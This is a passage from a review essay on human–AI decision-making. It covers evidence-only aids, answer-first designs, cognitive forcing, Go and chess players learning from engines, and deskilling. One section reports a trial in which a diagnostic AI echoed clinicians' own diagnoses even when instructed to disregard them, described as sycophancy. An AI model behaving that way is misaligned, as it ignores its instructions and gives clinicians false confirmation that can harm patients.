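| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
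| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Score differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so the order of the groups means little. The time differences are more reliable. Evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to each estimate, with no measurable gain in accuracy.

Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened the evidence in every round. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other. There is little sign that people read the evidence against a hunch first and then decided whether to look further, as someone testing the hunch might.

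Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided. Among those without AI, 92% named at least one fact about the person, compared with 66% of those who saw only a recommendation, 59% of those who had the evidence on the screen, and 55% of those who had it behind buttons. What people write down is a rough guide to what they thought about, but these answers don't suggest that evidence made them study the case more closely than a recommendation would have.

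Kornowicz's experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized difference, but too few to rule out a small benefit like the one Le and colleagues found. Each participant also made only four estimates, so one surprising case could ruin their score. The estimates were hard, too, and about a quarter of the participants did no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

### Evidence on the cases an AI finds hard

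Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a more detailed comparison, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants checked the accuracy of single sentences from answers written by Gemini, Google's AI model. For each sentence, a second AI had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and then judged whether the sentence was accurate. Because these steps were separate, the researchers could test nine combinations of which steps to show and which to hide. They also included a group with no help. The groups averaged about 72 people.

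The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. These were left for people because the AI would decide the sentences it was confident about. The AI judged 60.5% of the 280 correctly, and people working alone did better.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that measurably raised accuracy on these sentences, to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden judgment was right, the quotations raised accuracy to 79.3%, from 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

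People who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment along with the quotations did even better where the AI was right, at 84 to 86%. But where it was wrong, they did worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results without quotations made no measurable difference. The benefit seems to have come from the AI finding the relevant passage and showing it to people.

The researchers also tried a short debate, in which people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes balanced arguments will be enough, although the debate was only a single exchange.

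The main result could be due to chance. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be a roughly one in five chance that at least one would look this good. A second run with the quotations gave similar individual accuracy, at 75.1%. When the researchers combined the majority view of these people with the AI's confident judgments, they got 91.3% of all the sentences right, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the people with quotations took part later, and some may have done the task before, so practice could account for part of the difference.

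By the third round, practice had raised the accuracy of people without help from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the hard sentences, the quotations no longer gave people a measurable advantage, and the full display, with the AI's judgment and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. The researchers call the best form of help a "moving target". A design that a hospital or newsroom tests on new staff may well be wrong for the same staff a few months later.

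### Adding reasons to a recommendation

The fact-checking results suggest that adding an explanation to a recommendation does not combine the benefits of showing and withholding it. When the AI was wrong, showing its judgment alone did no statistically clear harm, but the harm was clear when people also saw a confidence score, or the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific and tied to the student's effort. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave its answer either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. Each participant also judged some examples without AI.

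When the AI was wrong, tutors made the same mistake 52% of the time without seeing its answer, 66% when they saw the answer alone and 75% when they also saw the reasoning. For members of the public, the figures were 54%, 76% and 80%. The reasoning also made people more likely to accept correct answers, so it mainly made the AI more persuasive. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed overall accuracy, and both added several seconds to a decision that otherwise took six or seven seconds.

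These participants always saw the AI's answer, so the experiment doesn't test evidence alone. The same is true of the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. In that experiment, written explanations did not measurably change how often people used the AI's prediction. Across all groups, people used 73% of its correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones.

Everyone in that experiment could open the source documents with a click, which may have limited the harm an explanation could do. But the explanations did replace some reading. Of the people who had one, 55 to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Some participants said they noticed errors in the AI's logic when its explanation didn't match the documents, which required reading both.

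In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes how convincing an explanation is from how faithful it is, meaning how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer. A language model can give a fluent reason that had little to do with its answer, and readers can't easily tell. They can check a quotation, however, by opening the page to see whether the words are there. The quotation may still be unrepresentative or come from a bad source, but those problems can arise with any evidence.

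### Why the results differ

The answer depends partly on how often the AI is right. In the house-price experiment, when the AI was right, people with the evaluative aid were about 7 percentage points less likely to be right than people given a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, they were about 21 points less likely to choose its answer. There were three price bands, so someone who avoided the AI's wrong answer could still choose the other wrong one. If people who avoided the AI's wrong answer always chose the right one, the two aids would lead to equally accurate decisions when the AI was right about 76% of the time. If they chose the right one only half the time, that figure would be about 61%.

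The AI in Le and colleagues' experiment was 50% accurate, which is well below that range and favours the evaluative aid. The hard sentences in the Google DeepMind experiment were at the bottom of the range, at 60.5%. Kornowicz's model was right 75% of the time, near the top, so one would expect roughly the small difference between the aids that was found. The house-price figures imply that with a 95% accurate AI, the evaluative aid would lower accuracy by 5 or 6 points. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because they assume that people would treat a better AI in the same way and that people judging incomes behave like people judging houses.

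Older results that Kornowicz cites fit this pattern. In 2019, Lai and Tan found that highlighting the important words in a text slightly improved people's judgments of it, and that adding recommendations from an AI that was 87% accurate improved them further. In 2020, Carton and colleagues used an AI that was less accurate than the people it advised, and neither its explanations nor its recommendations helped.

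Hiding a highly accurate AI's recommendation on every case is therefore hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Evidence-only aids are better used as the Google DeepMind researchers used them, for the cases the AI is unsure about. Like other kinds of selective advice, this works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

The effort of reading the evidence explains some of the remaining differences. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in the earlier studies they cite, only 10 to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Having the documents on the same page probably helped, though participants also had up to five minutes per claim. Having to click once still deterred more than a third of Kornowicz's participants at least once, even though money was at stake. People who don't read the evidence get no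 help from an evidence-only aid, but they can still take in a recommendation in two seconds.

Gajos and Mamykina sorted participants by how much they said they enjoyed mental effort. Among those given only the explanation, the people who enjoyed it more made 39% of the possible improvement in the later test, compared with 26% for the others. The two groups learned about equally from an explanation shown after they had answered. Evidence-only aids may help most when people would have thought about the problem anyway.

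Expertise has a less predictable effect. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment relied on the AI less than members of the public did, although they were no more accurate without it (70% versus 71%). With the AI, they were slightly less accurate overall because they rejected more of its correct answers. The people checking Gemini's sentences improved with practice, and the quotations then stopped helping them, perhaps because they had learned to find such passages themselves. If so, evidence is most useful to people who can recognize a good source but would struggle to find one, and experienced professionals may need it less.

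It also matters how easily people can get from the evidence to an answer. Evidence seems to improve decisions when this takes a step or two, and to do little when people would have to repeat the AI's whole calculation in their heads. Gajos and Mamykina's explanations were one step from the answer. Anyone who reads that avocados are high in fat, and sees avocado in one of the meals, knows which to choose. A quotation about the exact claim in a sentence is nearly as direct. By contrast, Kornowicz's participants had to weigh up to 20 weak clues about a stranger's income, and Le and colleagues' second group couldn't tell what the evidence was for.

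Evidence this direct is close to a recommendation, so it ought to mislead people when it is wrong. But an AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, and hiding the conclusion protects people from that mistake. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that this may be why their quotations did no harm, since passages copied word for word from real pages could be sound even where the AI's judgment was not. Hiding the conclusion does not protect people from mistakes in the evidence itself, such as a false reading of the ice on a wing, or the misleading weights that led Le and colleagues' participants to the wrong price for one house.

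## Does answering first improve the final decision?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took answering first and other kinds of cognitive forcing from medicine and applied them to AI aids. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

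The researchers randomly assigned each participant two of six designs. One design had no AI. Two showed the recommendation and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the recommendation.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its recommendation immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient on those meals from 8% to 27%, but the share was 49% among people without any AI. Across all the meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with an immediate recommendation (56%). The three forcing designs didn't differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

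Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, however, people rated their wish to use the system only slightly lower with forcing designs (3.62 on a five-point scale) than without them (3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex.

Forcing also seemed to help people more if they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's success at the whole task, including the choice of replacement, from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove, so the difference in benefit may be smaller than the whole-task results suggest.

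### Radiologists who kept their first answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested answering first with professionals doing familiar work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven of them saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the AI's estimates and could revise their answers.

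When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists who saw the flag right away agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Answering first reduced agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. On the findings that experts dispute least, the answer-first group was right slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%). These gaps are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

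The AI's display allowed a sharper test of anchoring. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a number and added a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. The triangle added almost no information beyond the number. Yet among radiologists who saw the AI immediately, the estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the 60% mark, compared with 11 points in the answer-first group. The extra influence was mostly on findings that didn't need urgent care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent ones.

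Radiologists who answered first largely ignored the AI afterward. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their answers. They had some reason to doubt it, because an earlier panel of radiologists had judged only 52% of the findings it flagged to be present. But the AI was more accurate overall than either group.

In the German mammography programme, however, radiologists accepted nearly half of the late alerts. Each alert pointed to one suspicious region, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to go back over 33 estimates for every dog. People are probably more willing to reopen a finished case for a single specific objection.

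Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists, who took about three minutes per image in both groups. But it made them less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful. A hospital that wants disagreements with the AI to prompt a second look may have to require one.

### When the AI repeats the clinician's answer

Doctors working on written cases have been more willing to change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinology specialists diagnosed difficult cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing an AI's answer. The specialists each corrected between 35% and 47% of the wrong diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. They had good reason to listen, since the AI's main diagnosis was right 57%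 of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), directly compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Seventy clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first listed their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted these into the AI with the case. Both groups could then see a comparison of their analysis with the AI's and discuss it with the AI.

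| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the first answers of the clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, though the plausible range is wide, from about 1 to 16 points.

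Stubbornness doesn't fully explain why the answer-first group did worse on those decisions. After these clinicians consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI also gave the two groups different advice. In an unplanned analysis of 29 cases from each group, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and in 3% when the AI went first. The AI's next steps included all of the clinician's in 52% of cases when the clinician went first and in 24% when the AI did.

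The AI sometimes echoed the clinician's answer even when instructed to disregard it. The researchers connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can develop because training rewards answers that people like. A clinician who finds all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list could easily take this as independent confirmation. If the AI copied them, its agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct, and it may have left out a diagnosis the clinician hadn't considered.

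The trial therefore can't show how much of the 8.9 points came from the order in which clinicians thought and how much came from the clinicians' answers influencing the AI. A designer can prevent that influence by having the AI analyse the case in a separate session, before it receives the clinician's answer, and then showing that analysis unchanged. The veterinary radiologists' AI didn't have this problem, because it analysed only the images.

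### When answering first increases the use of AI

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) found a large benefit from answering first. They gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant must decide whether to switch. People who could answer first and then consult ChatGPT got 67% of the puzzles right, compared with 49% for people who could consult it immediately and 33% for people without AI.

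ChatGPT's answers were always right, but people saw them only if they clicked on one of three ready-made questions. Those with immediate access clicked an average of 0.63 times over the two puzzles, which means many never consulted ChatGPT. The answer-first group averaged 1.33 clicks. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people consulting a reliable AI more often. Perhaps trying a puzzle first made them less sure of their own answer or more curious about the AI's.

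This is the opposite of what happened with the radiologists, and it would be harmful with an AI that was often wrong. The result is also tentative. The experiment used only two puzzles, so the 18-point gap amounts to about a third of a puzzle per person. The answer-first group also had two attempts at each puzzle. Their first attempts were right 38% of the time, not much better than the answers of people without AI. Some of their later improvement may have come from the second attempt itself, because the experiment had no group that answered twice without AI.

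### Does forcing just make people rely on AI less?

If forcing makes people reject right and wrong recommendations alike, it helps only when the AI is poor. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) roughly summarises the meal experiment this way, reporting that people relied less on both wrong and right predictions. The published averages can be used to check this. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove. Its middle column was not published, but it can be calculated from the accuracy formula because the AI was right on 75% of the meals.

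| Design | All meals | AI right (calculated) | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| Immediate recommendation | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Forcing | 57% | 67% | 27% |

Forcing reduced reliance on correct recommendations by about 5 points, but raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong. Someone who stops following the AI and answers as they would alone goes from 0% to 49% right on the meals the AI gets wrong, and from 100% to 40% on the meals it gets right. If forcing had only made some people do this, a 19-point gain where the AI was wrong would have come with a loss of about 23 points where it was right. The actual loss was much smaller, so forcing seems to have made people more selective as well as more sceptical.

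Better selection still doesn't guarantee better decisions. With these figures, the two kinds of design produce equal accuracy when the AI is about 79% accurate. The AI in the experiment was 75% accurate, close to that break-even point, which explains why overall accuracy hardly differed. With a 90% accurate AI, forcing would lower accuracy from about 66% to 63%. Rounding alone could move the break-even point by several percentage points.

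In the veterinary study, answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 67% of the time. That AI was 94% accurate across all findings, so showing its recommendation immediately should have led to slightly better decisions, and it did, with 91% accuracy against 90%. But accuracy is a crude measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing on any dog would have scored 93%.

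*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the objection by varying the quality of the advice. The experiment gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios, each with four possible plans and four possible reasons. Eighty participants answered before seeing an AI recommendation, and 80 saw it first. Half the recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel, and half contained a plausible teaching error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

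Both groups could revise their answers, which removes one of the problems with the puzzle experiment. When the advice was misleading, people who answered first had 1.91 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. If 50% of the other group chose both correctly, that would correspond to about 66% of those who answered first. People who answered first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation completely.

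When the advice was good, the odds of a right answer were 0.82 times as high for people who answered first, which would take a group from 50% right to 45%. This difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3. Yan's results support the view that answering first helps mainly by protecting people from bad advice, but they don't rule out that it makes people less accurate when the advice is good. A school whose AI was right far more than half the time would also benefit less from having people answer first.

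### Other ways to make people think

Answering first is impractical when the AI's product is long, because a person who had already written a report would have little need for the AI's draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore tested forcing steps that come after people see the AI's work but before they accept it. They had 214 people review five pieces of AI writing, each with the plan the AI had followed. The researchers had planted a mistake in each of three plans and carried it through to the draft.

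One group of participants picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. People who only looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who only considered what might fail. But no exercise was measurably better than doing neither after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

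The paper's more detailed statistical model seems to contradict even this modest result, because it gives people who looked for assumptions lower odds of judging the drafts correctly than people who did no exercise. However, the model ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw results and also reverses which tasks were hard. One possible explanation is that the model counted wrong judgments as right, in which case its results would favour looking for assumptions.

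Participants rated the combined exercise as the most helpful, although it had no measurable advantage in catching mistakes. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said that considering what might fail interrupted their thinking, while others felt it made them examine the plan more closely.

Another approach is to give people part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two tests of this, with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with suggestions alone, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, a full explanation probably makes the answer easy to check. Someone who can see the length of each step only has to add them up, and withholding some of the steps makes that harder.

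*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy mental effort less. The 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. People making this prediction may have too few clues to recognise a bad recommendation, even after a pause.

There is also little evidence so far that answering first prepares people to decide without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a trial in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims with an AI that was always right. One group saw the AI's answer first, while another saw the evidence and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. About eight days later, participants judged new claims without the AI's answers. Those who had committed first did no better than those who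 had seen the AI's answer first. Their odds of being right were about 21% lower, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

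## What Go and chess players learned from superhuman programs

The health-claims trial tested what people had learned after about eight days. Professional Go players have had years to study programs that play far better than they do. Tournaments ban these programs during matches, so the players' games there show what experts have learned from AI and can apply without it.

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Within two years, players could download programs stronger than any human.

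### Better moves after decades of little change

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, up to the 60th move of each game. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to find the best move in each position, then compared the player's estimated chance of winning after that move and after the move the player made. They subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100 to score the player's move. If the best move gave a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97.

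The researchers measured each game's novelty by the move at which it first departed from every earlier game in their database. An earlier departure meant a more novel game.

Move quality improved little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The first new move of a game improved by about 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.60 for other moves. Before superhuman AI, that first new move was 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. These figures don't prove that novelty caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave the question open.

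In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first 30 moves of 24,973 Go games from 2015 to 2019. Before a superhuman program became public, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance per move compared with the program's best choice. Afterwards, they lost about 0.76 points less, a fall of 30.5%. Each player makes 15 of the 30 moves, so the improvement adds up to roughly 11 points over an opening.

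A program scores the quality of moves, so players who copy programs will score well. But the higher-scoring moves also seem to win games. Younger professionals improved more than older ones, and their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1% to 58.5%.

### Memorised openings or better understanding?

Shin and colleagues found evidence that players had not made these gains only by memorising the programs' favourite openings. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves had improved too. Players also gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's best line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21.

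These tests make it unlikely that players were only repeating long sequences from memory. But a player can also memorise a program's second choice, or play a memorised pattern in one corner of an otherwise new position. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later game, as one would expect if they had prepared the corners at home.

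The gains are also concentrated early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, by 0.203 points per move across the first 30 moves and 0.050 across the first 180, so about two-thirds of the extra improvement came in the first 30. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had most to learn there, because an almost empty board offers the most options and players had relied on rules of thumb. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, since players can prepare only for positions that are likely to recur. Professionals probably memorised some patterns and also learned enough about why they work to respond well when an opponent departed from them.

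### What the open programs added

AlphaGo's developers published games it had played, including 50 against itself, but players couldn't use it to analyze their own positions. They could with open programs such as Leela Zero, released in October 2017. For any position, these programs show several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the likely replies. A player who prefers a different move can try it and see how much it lowers the estimated chance of winning.

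*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used this sequence of events to study what the players had learned from. It compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with Leela Zero's choices. The gap between the players and the program barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed clearly after the open programs became available, but only in the first 50 moves. The players showed no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140, where they lagged furthest behind.

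Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group because they had little access to the programs. After October 2017, the gap narrowed by 0.28 points more among players outside the army than among those serving. Between AlphaGo's victory and the release of the open programs, the difference was 0.08 points, which could be chance. Soldiers also have less time to practise, but those who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, played no measurably worse.

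Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that experts learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. The evidence fits that view, but the open programs also let players get feedback on their own mistakes as often as they liked, and by then players had had more time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The exact timing of the improvement is also uncertain, since Choi and colleagues date its start to another public program, Leela, in February 2017, and find that the improvement was small at first and grew each quarter.

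Go and chess programs display reasoning only in a loose sense. They show numbers and sequences of moves, without explaining in words why a move is good. In practice, they resemble Miller's evaluative AI because the player can pick a move and see what follows, but they also mark a recommended move. Go players improved while seeing both the recommendation and the results of their own choices, so a recommendation doesn't have to stop experts from exploring alternatives, at least when they are studying and have no decision to make.

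### Training partners and new ideas in chess

Chess computers helped people improve long before the machines could beat the best players. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who mostly couldn't until 1989. The data cover over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. Against a previously equal opponent, that lifts a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The effect of using a computer was probably larger, because the data showed only where players lived, not who owned a computer.

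In chess, only players weaker than the computers of the day benefited from them. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found no improvement among Go professionals after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program well below their level. Chess players with few local events to practise at gained the most, which suggests that computers mainly made up for a lack of human opponents. But players with access to computers became worse at exploiting human blunders, perhaps because computers don't make the mistakes that tired people do.

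Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess ideas that even the best players lacked. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns linked to particular plans, and called these patterns concepts. They kept the concepts that carried information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples, then chose positions to illustrate each one.

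Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and predicted continuation. Finally, they solved new positions based on the same concepts, without help.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it on new positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
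| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster placed a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opposing king. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four positions illustrating this concept, and later solved two of four new ones.

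All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Judging from the totals, three players apparently saw 12 positions per stage and the fourth saw 16, so together they would have solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player solved only one more position. The later positions may also have been easier, and there was no control group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards. Some players mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, so they may have learned an idea without yet trusting it.

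Grandmasters can work out much of what a bare sequence of moves means. Weaker players often can't, and *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that the lines engines recommend are frequently too hard for them to follow. An alternative is to recommend the move that works best given how the person is likely to play afterwards. Simulations in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) support this approach.

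### When help replaces practice

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. The 216 participants belonged to chess clubs, had trained for at least a year, and practised at home against a chess program. Everyone got automatic tips at critical moments. Half could also ask the AI to reveal the best move whenever they wanted, even before trying to find it themselves.

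Those who got only the automatic tips improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also ask for moves. People who could ask rarely did so at first, but by the end they were asking for a move every three to four turns. Strong players did this too, and in interviews participants said they knew it would hurt their learning. The difference between the groups was still there weeks later. Both groups got some help from the AI, so the trial can't show whether moves on demand were worse than no AI at all.

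Reviewing games afterwards avoids this problem, but players don't always choose the most useful games to review. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for the AI's analysis after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on successes made their later play worse and feedback on failures improved it.

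### More uniform play

Go professionals have also come to play more alike. *The dual edges of AI* tracks the first eight moves played in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns had made up 8 to 13% of those played. After the first strong public program came out, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that players had almost never used reached 18.7%.

The convergence was strongest among the best players. Among the top tenth of professionals, the ten most common patterns of 2021 rose from 4.0% of those played in 2003 to 66.8% in 2021. Among the weakest tenth, the share rose from 2.5% to 52.6%. Choi and colleagues think the best players understood the programs' ideas more fully and, with no better human to learn from, had more reason to study them.

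This loss of variety is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measure different things. Players can depart from past games sooner and still all adopt the same new corner patterns. The new patterns are also better because they leave the two sides more evenly matched, so some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

Uniformity does little harm in Go if the programs are right, but it could do more in medicine. Doctors who have all learned from the same AI may make the same mistakes it does, even when they answer without seeing its recommendation, which would make a second opinion less useful.

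There is less evidence that players have become worse at analysing for themselves. Their unaided moves improved in the opening and did not visibly decline later in the game. But Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, as saying that players' post-game discussions became "almost meaningless" once a program could identify every error. A profession that stops holding such discussions might find it harder to notice when a program is wrong, though Go players have little reason to worry about this while the programs are so much stronger than they are.

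### What made the learning possible

Go players commit to a move in a real game and study the AI's answer afterwards, so each lesson starts from their own judgment. Because AI is banned during matches, they have a reason to learn. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* that traditional chess skills no longer gave players a competitive advantage in tournaments that allow engines during play.

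However, a ban leaves people making worse decisions than the AI would. Even after improving, Go professionals lost about 1.7 points per opening move compared with the program. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes between people improving with AI and a human-AI team outperforming both of its members, and the Go results show only the first. A hospital that withheld a superior AI from its doctors to help them learn would have to accept some wrong diagnoses in the meantime.

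In Go and chess, players also agree that the goal is to win, and each game has a clear result. A reliable program can show which move was the mistake, and players can then return to that position and try other moves as many times as they like.

A judge could write a ruling before reading an AI's opinion, and a court could require this. The other two conditions are mostly not met. A judge gets no clear result for defendants kept in jail (the selective labels problem) and can't go back and try the other decision. A successful appeal shows that other judges disagreed, which is weaker feedback than losing a game. There is no agreed measure of whether a sentence is the right length.

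Doctors can learn more easily from their diagnoses than from their treatments. A biopsy can settle what a scan showed, and a radiologist can reopen the image and look again. A hospital could copy the grandmasters' three stages using old scans with known outcomes, so the exercise wouldn't affect anyone's care. With treatment, a doctor can't give the same patient two different drugs and compare the results. The physicians who treated imaginary patients misjudged the drug even though they saw every outcome immediately.

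A minister's work meets almost none of these conditions. Major decisions are rare, their effects may take years to appear, and other events affect the results. The minister could decide before consulting the AI, but has little reason to wait when its advice is already available.

Simulation might supply some of the missing practice. Gaessler and Piezunka note that companies already hire consultants to play their competitors in "war games", and suggest that AI could take this role. A practice game of Go has the same rules as a real one, but a simulated trade dispute depends on the AI's assumptions about how other governments behave, so a minister who practised on it could learn the AI's mistakes along with its insights.

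## When reliance on AI answers weakens skill

Go tournaments ban AI, which makes players work without it. Most doctors, pupils and programmers face no similar ban, so AI may do the work that would otherwise have built their skills or kept them fresh. Deskilling affects people who already have a skill, but a beginner who gets answers from the start may never form one. Yuhe Ke and colleagues, writing about medical training in 2026, call this "never-skilling". People may also misjudge what they can do alone and so see no reason to practise.

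### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for cancers and for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen during the procedure. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

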